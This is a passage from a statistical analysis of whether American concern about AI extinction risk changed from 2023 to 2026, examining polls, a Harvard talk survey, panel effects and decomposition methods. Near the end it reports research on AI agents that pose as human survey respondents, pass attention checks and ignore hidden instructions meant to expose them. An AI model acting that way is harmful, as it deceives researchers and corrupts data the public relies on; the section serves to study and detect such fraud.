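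The share expecting more good fell by 4 points, from 38% to 34%. The other 7 points of the rise in people expecting more harm match a fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. The totals don't show who changed, because some people may have moved from good to no opinion while others moved from no opinion to harm. But a good part of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The rise had stopped by September 2026, when 53% expected more harm in the latest Quinnipiac University Poll.

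Gallup and Bentley University ask a similar question about AI in general. The news outlet Semafor reports that nearly 40% of US adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, nearly half said so. Semafor also reports that attitudes had improved during the previous two years, so the share must have been higher than 31% in 2023, and at least part of the latest rise was a return towards that earlier level.

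Rethink Priorities asks how much people worry about AI's impact on their lives and on society. In its surveys, the share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 to 68% in June 2023 and 56% in early 2025. The share who worried at least "a fair amount" therefore rose from roughly 28% to 44% in two years.

Rethink Priorities also reports the change as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random person from the later survey worries more than a random person from the earlier one, normally with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 if nothing has changed. For early 2025, it was 0.59 compared with April 2023 and 0.57 compared with June 2023. These figures compare random pairs of people, so they don't show how many individuals became more worried. They therefore don't support Rethink Priorities' interpretation that 57–59% of adults would report more worry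 than they would have in 2023.

This series also switched to a different kind of survey just when worry rose. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked the question in surveys about AI policy and the CAIS statement. From mid-2024 it used Pulse, a large survey about charitable giving and a range of causes. People might answer differently when AI is one subject among many. Worry hardly changed between the two Pulse surveys, where the setting stayed the same (the probability of superiority was 0.51, and 0.5 means no difference).

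*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the most tightly controlled comparison, though it covers only four months. The center surveyed the same probability-based panel in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2, so opinion may not have changed.

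| Series | What stayed the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Pollster, adult population, question since 2022 | 2021 wording; some telephone interviews after June 2024 | 52% in 2023, 52% in 2026 |
| YouGov, extinction | Pollster, opt-in panel, question | Adults became adult citizens; preceding questions | 46% in April 2023, 45% in spring 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | Pollster, adult population, question | Other questions in the survey | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 |
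| Gallup-Bentley | Pollsters, adult population | Not reported | 31% in 2025, nearly 40% in 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities | Pollster, adult population, question | Subject of the surrounding survey | 28% in April 2023, 44% in early 2025 |
| Annenberg | Panel, question, mostly the same people | Some of the other questions | 42% in early 2026, 39.5% that summer |

### Why the series disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from when each series starts. Readings on YouGov's extinction question were lowest in late 2024 and March 2025, so a series that began around then would start from a low point. Quinnipiac published its first result in April 2025, and Gallup's comparison also starts in 2025. Pew surveyed people in August 2024 and June 2025, before and after YouGov's low readings, so it would have missed a dip that began and ended between those dates.

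Answers to a second YouGov question support this account. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. It was 46% in spring 2026. If Quinnipiac's respondents changed their views at the same time as YouGov's, most of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise happened in the two months after its first poll. But YouGov probably asked the same samples both questions, so one unusual sample could have lowered both figures in late 2024.

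Quinnipiac has one question that goes back to 2023, about whether employed people are concerned that AI will make their jobs obsolete. The share who were concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The rise is 9 points from 2025 but only 6 from 2023, and a 6-point rise is barely more than chance could produce with about 800 workers in each sample.

Rethink Priorities' results don't fit a dip so well. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 people between February and April 2025, when YouGov's extinction figure was near its lowest, and found slightly more worry than in the previous summer. Perhaps fear of extinction fell for a while as other worries grew, or perhaps YouGov's samples in those months were unusual in some way that weighting didn't correct.

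The answer options also affect the results. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in 2026. Quinnipiac offers only more good or more harm, and people who can't choose have to volunteer that they don't know. Someone with mixed feelings could give Pew the same answer every year while switching from "don't know" to "more harm" in Quinnipiac's poll. In June 2026 AIPI asked voters a version of Pew's question with "totally neutral" as the middle option, and only 19% chose it. Concern (56%) and excitement (18%) were both higher than in Pew's survey that month.

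The questions also differ in subject. The share of Americans who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, and from 56% to 70% in one year in Quinnipiac's. Worry about jobs could make people expect more harm from AI in their daily lives without making them think extinction is more likely.

Even attitudes to jobs don't all move together. YouGov found that the share of workers expecting AI to reduce employment in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while Americans were becoming more negative about AI's effect on society. It rose again to 41% by spring 2026. The share concerned about losing their own job or hours was 35% in both July 2023 and June 2025, and 36% in spring 2026. It seems to have dipped in between, as concern about extinction did. MarketingProfs reports that 72% were not concerned in late 2024,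 so at most 28% were.

### July 2023 to March 2026

For the public as a whole, the series that cover nearly all the time between the voter poll and the Harvard talk show little or no change. Pew's figure was 52% just after the voter poll and again three months after the talk. On YouGov's extinction question, the figure was 46% before the voter poll, 43% after it, and 45% just after the talk.

The 95% interval for the change in YouGov's figure since April 2023 runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 3. For the change since November 2023, it runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 7. A modest rise is possible, but these data do not support a rise of 20 points.

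The voter poll covered voters, while Pew and YouGov sampled adults. Voters' opinions could have changed more than other adults' did, but the difference would have to be extreme. If two-thirds of adults are voters and their concern had risen by 15 points while concern among all adults stayed the same, concern among non-voters would have had to fall by 30 points. In the spring 2026 survey, 52% of Kamala Harris voters and 47% of Donald Trump voters were concerned about extinction. Both figures are a little above the national 45%, which doesn't look like the result of a surge among voters.

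The evidence for a real change is stronger among young adults, which matters for the comparison with the student survey of April 2024. Pew's figure for people under 30 closest to that date is 39%, from August 2024. A straight line between its surveys of June 2025 and June 2026 would put the figure for March 2026 at about 53%, a rise of 14 points. If agreement with the CAIS statement rose by the same amount among Harvard undergraduates, about 54% of them would have agreed by the time of the talk. That would still be well below the 70% of voters in 2023, and far below 93%.

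Young people's fear of extinction probably didn't grow that much, however. In April 2023, YouGov found younger adults much more worried about it than older ones. By spring 2026, 43% of those under 30 were concerned, compared with 48% of people aged 45 to 64 and 44% of those over 65. The margin of error for the under-30s is about 7 points, because the sample included only 282 of them, but they were no longer clearly more worried about extinction than older adults. Over the same years, Pew found young people's concern about AI in daily life catching up with that of older people.

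Older people show the opposite mismatch, so which age group seems most worried about AI depends on the question. In the summer of 2026, 59% of Americans aged 65 and over told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any age group. In Annenberg's survey, which began the same summer, only 30% of that age group expected AI to be bad for the country, the lowest share of any.

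### Why concern is only a proxy for priority

All of these series measure concern, worry or expected harm, and the CAIS statement asks for a prioritisation view. The two can be linked with a simple sum:

**change in agreement = b × change in concern + change unrelated to concern**

Here b is the number of points by which agreement with the CAIS statement rises for each extra point of concern. Nobody has measured b, because no pollster has repeated both questions together. If b were 1 and concern had risen by 7 points, the top of YouGov's interval, agreement among voters would have risen from 70% to 77%. The remaining 16 points of the gap with the Harvard audience would have to come from the last term or from differences between the surveys.

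The last term could be large, because news coverage or a politician's speech could make AI risk a higher priority for people without changing their answers to Pew or YouGov.

In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. If Annenberg had asked only about AI's impact on the country, it would have missed the 12-point change in what people wanted done. Local worries about electricity and water probably contributed more to that change than fear of extinction, so it is no evidence that support for the CAIS statement grew. It does show that one attitude to AI can change within months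 while others stay about the same.

Agreement could also rise as people without an opinion form one. In the voter poll, 19% took neither side. If that share has shrunk in the same proportion as the "no opinion" group in Quinnipiac's daily-life question, and the newly decided split the same way as everyone else, agreement would rise by about 6 points, to 76%, without anyone changing sides. But in YouGov's series, the share who were unsure about extinction was higher in 2026 than in 2023.

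The closest thing to a measure of which global dangers people prioritize is a question that YouGov (2025) labels as one it tracks. In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war was the choice of 55%, a pandemic of 26% and AI of 16%. Among people under 30, 21% chose AI. The CAIS statement names the same three risks, though the YouGov question is about likelihood rather than priority. Later results would show whether AI is gaining on the other two.

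## Whether minds changed or different people answered

Even when a pollster keeps a question the same for years, the people who answer it change. If worried people make up a larger share of the second sample than of the first, reported worry rises even though nobody has changed their mind. This is called composition change, and it happens when the population changes or when different members of it choose to respond.

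The people who make up a population usually change too slowly to shift its overall opinion much in three years. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were concerned about AI rose 13 points, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Over that time, about a quarter of the age group turned 30 and were replaced by people who turned 18. If everyone had kept their original opinion, the share concerned would have to be 52 points higher among the newcomers than among the people they replaced. That is implausible, so either many young adults became more concerned or the 2026 survey reached a different mix of young adults.

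When a survey records people's party, readers can check whether a change in the party mix explains a trend. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected local officials, from spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Each used a fresh random sample of about 500. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. The share of Republicans in the sample also rose, from 55% to 59%, and Republicans support regulation less than Democrats do. If support within each party had stayed at its 2022 level, the new mix would have lowered overall support by about 1 point. Overall support rose because it grew within both parties, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

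That check covers only party affiliation. Officials of any party who had begun to worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the second survey.

### Net change and individual change

Suppose a pollster questions the same 1,000 people twice, and the share who agree that AI risk should be a priority rises from 60% to 65%. That rise can occur whether few or many of them changed their answers.

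| | Agreed both times | Stopped agreeing | Started agreeing | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people changed | 600 | 0 | 50 | 350 |
| Many people changed | 450 | 150 | 200 | 200 |

The net change is the number who started agreeing minus the number who stopped, which is 50 people, or 5 points, in both rows. But 50 people changed their answer in the first row and 350 in the second. When as many people change their answers as in the second row, next month's result could easily be different again. Two separate samples would show 60% and 65% in either case. They would also show those figures if nobody had changed their mind but more supporters had answered the second time.

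Questioning the same people again also makes the net change more precise, because people who give the same answer twice add no chance variation to it. If *g* is the share who start agreeing, *l* the share who stop and *n* the number of people:

**standard error of the change = √((g + l − (g − l)²) / n)**

If 10% of people adopt a view and 5% drop it, the share holding it rises by 5 points. The standard error of that change is 1.2 points when the same 1,000 people answer twice, compared with 2.2 points for two separate samples of 1,000. A panel study would need about 470 people to detect the rise reliably, while a repeated cross-section would need about 1,470 at each date.

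Pollsters don't always publish how individual people's answers changed, even when they have the data. For example, mostly the same people answered Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, but the published change in the share expecting harm from AI is a net figure, which doesn't show how many people switched in each direction.

### The swing voters of 2012

The clearest demonstration that polls can move because different people answer them comes from the 2012 US presidential campaign. In mid-September, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in the polling average. Commentators agreed that Obama did badly in the first debate, on 3 October, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls conducted over the following week.

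Gelman, Goel and colleagues argue in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that most of this swing never happened. They noticed that when Obama's support in Pew's polls fell from 51% in September to 46% just after the debate, the share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed how people remembered their 2008 vote, or fewer of his 2008 voters were answering. Pew had polled different people each time, so its figures could not show which had happened.

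Gelman and colleagues followed individuals through a daily survey on the Xbox gaming console. They analysed 336,805 interviews with 83,283 people who had each answered at least once before the debate. The panel was very different from the electorate, since 93% of its members were men and two-thirds were under 30. But members had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they joined, so the researchers knew what kinds of voters were answering each day.

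When the researchers adjusted the Xbox survey for age, sex, race, education and state, it showed a six-point drop in Obama's support in the four days after the debate, much like the published polls. When they also adjusted for the political traits people had reported when they joined, the drop shrank to 2 to 3 points. Democrats had been less likely than Republicans to take the survey for about two weeks, but by the third debate they were taking part as much as before.

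The researchers also looked at 12,425 people who answered both the week before and the week after the debate. They estimated that 3% of the electorate had changed their choice, mostly from Obama to "other", a category that included the undecided. Only 0.5% had moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% had moved from Romney to Obama.

A panel run by the research organisation RAND supports this account. RAND paid 3,666 people two dollars for each interview, and about 80% responded each week, so how people felt that week had little influence on who took part. Among people who chose one of the two main candidates, Obama's share never fell below 51% in RAND's panel, while in Pew's polls it fell from 55% to 48%.

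Other panel surveys, Gelman and colleagues note, find much larger shifts in both directions, which mostly cancel out.

### Polls taken after AI news

The same thing could happen to a poll on AI risk taken just after an AI company discloses that its agents have misbehaved. Suppose half of all adults are worried about AI, and the response rate is normally 2% among both the worried and the unworried. If the news raises the rate to 2.4% among the worried only, they will make up 54.5% of the sample. The poll will show worry rising by more than 4 points even though nobody changed their mind, and weighting by age or education probably won't remove the error.

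Even small shifts in willingness to respond can look like changes in opinion. YouGov's figure for concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, a 28% increase in the odds. A change in who answered could explain the whole rise if concerned people became 28% more likely, relative to everyone else, to be in the sample. For Pew's jump from 38% to 52% in 2023, they would have had to become 77% more likely, which is much harder to believe, particularly because Pew used a standing panel recruited for surveys on many subjects.

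The comparison with 2012 is limited because the Xbox survey was openly about the election, while an invitation to a general survey often doesn't mention AI, so AI news may have little effect on who opens it. The direction of any effect is also hard to predict. Alarmed people might be keener to answer, or might avoid the subject, as Democrats apparently did after a bad debate.

News may also change people's minds. Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) found in nine panel datasets that people's views on immigration stayed very stable through major economic and political shocks. But immigration is an old political issue, and many people are still forming an opinion about AI, so their views on it may be less stable.

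After AI news, a pollster with a standing panel could check whether a different mix of people answered by looking up what this month's respondents said about AI before the news. If they were already more worried than the whole panel in last year's survey, part of the apparent rise comes from who answered. Repeating the poll a month later would also help, because willingness to respond may return to normal quickly, as it did in 2012.

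### One evening at Harvard as a panel study

In the event survey, Kestin and Soares compared the same 89 people before and after the talk, so any difference can't come from a change in who answered. Comparing everyone who filled in each form could have been misleading. If the 40 people who completed only the first form had put the risk at 40% on average, and the other 89 had put it at 50.5%, the average would have risen by about 3 points just because the 40 dropped out.

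Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which Kestin and Soares report as a shift of 6 points, and the median rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the shift look much larger than it was. Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of the band the attendee chose. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when sorted. When enough people moved up for the 45th answer to fall in the 60–80% band instead of the 40–60% band, the median jumped by 20 points, the distance between the midpoints. A change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, while a change from 41% to 59% would count as zero.

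Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 (83%) moved up. The ratio compares the probability of this result if each person had an 83% chance of moving up with its probability if each had a 50% chance. Because the 83% comes from the same data, the ratio favours a shift as strongly as it can. Still, a fair coin would produce 29 or more heads in 35 tosses only about once in 17,000 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation.

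Strong agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares don't give the number of people who moved in each direction, but their formula produces their likelihood ratio of 223 to 1 if 17 people moved up the scale and 3 moved down. That would mean about 20 people changed their answer.

People who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| Exposure before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Same | Lowered it | Average change |
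|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The only attendee who had heard nothing also moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to assess the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. This explanation is speculative because only two experts changed their answer.

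The familiarity question appeared only on the second form, so someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known little before. This would make newcomers appear to have changed their views more than they did.

Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It went up for 31 people and down for 7, and people who raised their risk estimate also tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. The results are consistent with that, but a persuasive evening can make people more confident whether or not their beliefs have become more accurate.

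### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The evening had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. Some people pick a different band when they answer the same question twice, but that should produce about as many falls as rises. If it explains all 6 falls, perhaps it also explains 6 of the 29 rises, which leaves a net shift of 23 people. Organisers could measure a talk's effect by randomly assigning registrants to it or to a talk on another subject, then questioning both groups afterwards.

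Filling in the first form could have influenced people's answers on the second. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) tested this concern by varying the design of six well-known political science experiments among 13,163 US adults. As its title indicates, their paper, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, favours asking the same question before and after in most cases. But researchers in those experiments could compare randomly assigned groups, which was not possible at Harvard because everyone heard the same talk.

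Social pressure is harder to rule out, because a panel study records changes in answers, and people can change an answer without changing their mind. *Observational Equivalence in Explaining Attitude Change* addresses the same problem in explaining the shift in white Americans' reported views of Black Americans. Real change, a wish to give acceptable answers, party loyalty and a change in how well the questions work could all produce the same published percentages. At Harvard, any wish to please the speaker would have raised answers, just as real persuasion would.

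The 40 people who completed only the first form might have reacted differently from the 89 who completed both. At least 23 of the 40 would have had to lower their estimates to cancel out the net upward shift of 23 people. This seems very unlikely, since only 6 of the 89 lowered theirs. But the effect could quite possibly be weaker. If none of the 40 changed their view, the share of people who raised their estimate falls from 33% to 22%.

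Kestin and Soares also didn't survey attendees again later, so the shift may have faded by the following week. Attendees answered anonymously, but organisers could still match each person's answers by letting people choose a code word and enter it again in a survey a month later.

Despite these limits, the evening is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change what people say about AI risk, particularly people who are new to the subject. But it is not evidence that opinion changed between 2023 and 2026, because nobody in the hall had answered the question in 2023. The 93% who agreed with the CAIS statement on arrival had formed that view beforehand, and a single survey can't show when.

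The result might seem to support a rise indirectly, since far more people have heard the case for AI risk since 2023. But attendees who had heard a great deal about it did not arrive with significantly higher estimates than those who had heard a little. If hearing the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, the well-informed should have started higher. (Self-selection might hide such an effect, as newcomers who choose this talk may already be unusually worried.)

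An effect of this size would also need a huge audience to move national opinion. If a tenth of US adults had heard something equally persuasive and kept the full 6-point increase, the national average would have risen by only 0.6 points.

### A community that changes its members

The Effective Altruism Survey has followed a self-selected group for much longer. Its respondents are people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Since 2015, respondents have rated how highly the movement should prioritise various causes, on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority.

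In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the highest-rated cause. By 2024, AI risk was rated just as highly. About 1,850 people rated the causes that year. About 70% of respondents considered AI risk a top or near-top priority, including 35% who chose "top priority". Only AI risk and animal welfare received higher ratings in 2024 than in 2022.

The survey has measured this prioritisation view several times in the same community, which a book talk can't do, but the published trend compares each year's average and doesn't follow individuals. People have joined and left the movement since 2015, and different members may answer the survey each time.

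Level of engagement was the strongest predictor of how respondents rated the causes. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher, while less engaged ones favoured climate change and global health. If less engaged people stopped taking part, the average rating for AI risk would rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, if highly engaged respondents rate AI risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average and the rest rate it at 3.6, an increase in the highly engaged share from 50% to 70% raises the overall average from 3.90 to 4.02.

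People had an obvious reason to leave the movement. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in November 2022. The survey's analysts mention that this may have affected the trends by reducing funding and activity.

Another result counts against a simple change of membership. People who believe that effects on the very long-term future matter most also tend to rate AI risk higher. If the rise since 2022 had come from more of these people answering, agreement with that belief should have risen too, but it fell slightly. Some members may have come to see AI as a danger within their own lifetimes, which would lead them to give it higher priority without changing how they value the distant future.

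The statistical models include years of involvement and engagement, but they compare people within the 2024 survey, so they can't separate members who changed their minds from members who joined or left. A simple improvement would be to compare ratings in each survey since 2020 using only people who had joined by then. This would remove the effect of newcomers, but not of people leaving. Linking individuals' answers across years would remove both effects for people who answered more than once.

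### When repeated questions change the answers

Panel studies can produce false trends through panel conditioning, which occurs when taking part in surveys changes what people believe or how they answer. Someone who has never thought about extinction from AI may read about it after a pollster asks, and so give a different answer next time. People may also remember their previous answer and repeat it, which would hide a real change. At Harvard, only about an hour separated the two forms.

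Amaya, Hatley and Lau tested for this in Pew's American Trends Panel (*Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, 2021). The panel's longest-serving members had taken 58 surveys on average by October 2020. After a survey on news habits in November 2019, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 people to get no more questions on the subject for 11 months. They invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. In August 2020, both groups answered again, along with people who had just joined.

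Amaya and colleagues found no sign that repeated questions had made people more politically engaged. People who had received more surveys were less likely to say they followed government and current affairs most of the time (50%, compared with 57% of those who had received fewer). Similarly, 18% of existing members in the group that received fewer surveys said they often discussed politics, compared with 24% of new members. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people answer more honestly once they trust the pollster.

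More honest answers can create a false trend. If the same people had answered at the start and end of those 11 months, greater honesty alone could have produced a 7-point drop, with no change in how they followed the news. That drop is larger than most of the changes in concern about AI since 2023. The effect is probably smaller for Pew's question about AI in daily life, because Pew asks it only about once a year, among many other subjects.

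People also leave panels, and those who stay may differ from those who go. The change in a panel's results therefore has three parts:

**observed change = real change + panel conditioning + effect of people leaving**

A pollster can estimate the combined effect of the last two by asking a fresh sample from the same population the same question at the second date. If 60% of panel members and 55% of the fresh sample agree, those two effects may account for the 5-point difference, though some of it could be chance.

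### Answers from bots and bogus respondents

All of this assumes that a person answered the questions sincerely. In an opt-in survey, some respondents answer at random to collect rewards, and AI agents can now fill in whole questionnaires.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 people from November 2024. 18% of respondents said yes to at least one of four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, such as whether they had visited the International Space Station, to which 10% said yes. Only 1% gave a written answer that looked AI-generated, though subtler cases may have been missed.

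Bogus respondents can inflate agreement on agree-or-disagree questions because many of them say yes to everything. In Mercer's survey, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions. After he removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the share fell to 1%. Suppose 60% of real respondents agree with the CAIS statement and every bogus respondent does. If the bogus share grows from 5% to 15% between two polls, agreement rises from 62% to 66% with no change in opinion.

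AI agents could be harder to catch. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an agent that adopts a persona with a set age, education and income, remembers its earlier answers and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

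According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), between 10 and 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election. So few were enough because those polls were very close. Adding 52 fake supporters to the voter poll would have raised agreement from 70% to about 71.5%. Raising agreement from 60% to 65% in a poll of 1,000 people would take about 143 fake supporters.

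Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is far easier than joining a panel, building a believable history and going undetected. They also complain that others can't check Westwood's result because he withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

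A Prolific-funded study supports their view. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. The figure was about 16% at a 13th company, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial interest and said outsiders couldn't test its detection tool.

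*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) offers a better check because it also includes 211 people tested in person. The five tests included typing patterns and instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one test, compared with 6% on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

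Suspected AI responses also changed a result in that study. Ratings of how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys were higher in these responses than in the others. With them included, the average rating among Mechanical Turk respondents was well above the average among people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed them, the two averages no longer differed significantly.

Surveys that anyone can open are the most vulnerable to fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a 2025 survey on foot care that its organisers publicised partly through social media. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. A week later they had 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of them.

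Contamination is a particular problem for trends because it probably changed between 2023 and 2026. Agents that can complete a survey unaided are recent, so an opt-in poll from 2026 could contain a kind of answer that barely existed when YouGov conducted the voter poll. It is also unclear whether such agents would tend to agree that AI risk should be a priority. Pew's panel is much safer because Pew recruits members offline by random sampling, so a bot can't sign itself up.

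## Whether statistical adjustment can isolate the change

Researchers can no longer ask the questions that were missing in 2023, so any estimate of how much opinion changed between the three polls has to come from statistical adjustment. Statisticians have good methods for making different samples comparable, but all of them need information that links the samples. The voter poll, the student survey and the event survey share very little besides the CAIS statement.

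### Three results and seven unknowns

Each poll's result can be written as a sum:

**result = baseline + population effect + date effect + measurement effect**

The population effect here includes self-selection. The sum leaves out chance, which is small next to gaps of 23 and 30 points. With the voter poll's 70% as the baseline, the student survey and the event survey each add three effects, for population, date and way of asking. Including the baseline, that makes seven unknowns, but there are only three results.

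Many combinations of effects reproduce those results exactly. Here are two, with the effects in the same order as in the formula.

| | Voter poll | Student survey | Event survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion rose | 70 | 70 − 40 + 10 + 0 = 40 | 70 + 0 + 20 + 3 = 93 |
| Opinion fell | 70 | 70 − 20 − 10 + 0 = 40 | 70 + 40 − 20 + 3 = 93 |

If opinion rose as in the table, national agreement went up by 20 points in under three years, and the people who came to hear Soares were no more inclined to agree than anyone else. If it fell, agreement dropped by 20 points and the talk attracted an exceptionally worried audience. Other surveys make both accounts hard to believe, but the three percentages fit both perfectly. They would also fit almost any other date effect, because a different population effect can always compensate.

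In statistical terms, the date effect is not identified, which means that even unlimited data of the same kind would leave more than one possible value for it. If each poll had questioned a million people, the results would be more precise, but both rows of the table would still fit them.

A fourth poll would help only if it overlapped with the others. If YouGov had given voters its July 2023 questionnaire again in March 2026, the result would be the baseline of 70 plus the date effect for March 2026, so subtracting 70 would isolate that effect. A survey at a book talk in Chicago in 2025 would instead add one result and three new unknowns.

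People usually get around the problem by assuming that some of the effects are zero, often without noticing. Reading the whole 23 points as a trend assumes that the population and measurement effects are zero. The three results give no better support for reading none of it as a trend, which assumes that the date effect is zero.

The sum also assumes that a date has the same effect on everybody, which is badly wrong for at least one question about AI.

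### Changes that cancel out

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition separates changes within groups from changes in the groups' sizes. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed it to compare rates between populations, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder later applied the idea to wage gaps. For a question about concern, it is:

**change in total = Σ (average share × change in concern) + Σ (average concern × change in share)**

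The Σ means adding up over all groups, and each average is taken over the two dates.

Pew Research Center's figures for concern about AI in daily life, broken down by age, make a good example. The calculation also needs each age group's share of the adult population. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025), people aged 65 and over were 18% of the population in 2024 and children were 21.5%, so people aged 65 and over were about 23% of adults. *Demographic Variation by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024*, by Westrick-Payne and Brown, also gives 18% of the population for people aged 50 to 64, which is again about 23% of adults. That leaves 54% of adults for the two younger groups, roughly 20% under 30 and 34% aged 30 to 49. The oldest group's share is growing by about 0.4 points a year, so the table shifts 1 point from the 50-to-64 group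 to the oldest group between 2023 and 2026.

| Age | Share of adults | Concerned | Effect of changed answers | Effect of changed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% → 20% | 42% → 55% | +2.60 | 0 |
| 30–49 | 34% → 34% | 48% → 51% | +1.02 | 0 |
| 50–64 | 23.5% → 22.5% | 59% → 47% | −2.76 | −0.53 |
| 65 and over | 22.5% → 23.5% | 61% → 59% | −0.46 | +0.60 |
| All adults | 100% | 52.3% → 52.8% | +0.40 | +0.07 |

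The decimals are there only to make the columns add up. The total change of about half a point could easily be due to chance. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023) gives a margin of error of 1.4 points for that year's 11,201 respondents. The margin in 2026 was 1.8 points, so the margin for the change is about 2.3 points.

Changes among adults under 30 raised the national figure by 2.6 points, and changes among people aged 50 to 64 lowered it by almost exactly as much. Population ageing changed it by less than a tenth of a point. A single date effect of zero would match the national total but be wrong by 12 or 13 points for two of the four age groups.

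The decomposition can mislead when people can move between the groups. Suppose 60% of people who have heard a lot about AI are concerned, compared with 45% of everyone else, and the share who have heard a lot grows from one-third to two-thirds. Overall concern rises by 5 points, and the formula attributes all of it to the changed shares. But if hearing about AI made people worry, those 5 points are a real change in opinion. This problem doesn't arise when the groups are generations, because people can't change their year of birth.

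### How a comparison can get the direction wrong

Imagine that only two of Pew's figures had survived, the 61% for people over 65 in 2023 and the 55% for people under 30 in 2026. Concern would seem to have fallen by 6 points. The missing figure for under-30s in 2023 shows what happened:

**55 − 61 = (55 − 42) + (42 − 61) = 13 − 19 = −6**

Concern among under-30s rose by 13 points, but they had started 19 points below over-65s. Comparing under-30s in 2023 (42%) with over-65s in 2026 (59%) is just as misleading. It suggests a rise of 17 points, although concern among over-65s fell by 2.

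The same 6-point drop can also be split using the older group's 2026 figure:

**55 − 61 = (59 − 61) + (55 − 59) = −2 − 4 = −6**

This calculation gives a fall of 2 points over time instead of a rise of 13. Both calculations are correct, because one measures the change among older people and the other measures the change among younger people.

The comparison between voters in 2023 and a Harvard audience in 2026 has the same structure, but both intermediate figures are missing. Nobody knows how many voters would have agreed with the CAIS statement in March 2026, or how many people at a similar talk would have agreed in July 2023.

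### Poststratification and its multilevel version

When two samples contain different kinds of people, an analyst can try to reweight one to match the other. In poststratification, the analyst divides the population into cells, such as women under 30 with a degree, and combines the cells according to their true sizes:

**estimate = Σ (cell's share of the population × agreement in the cell)**

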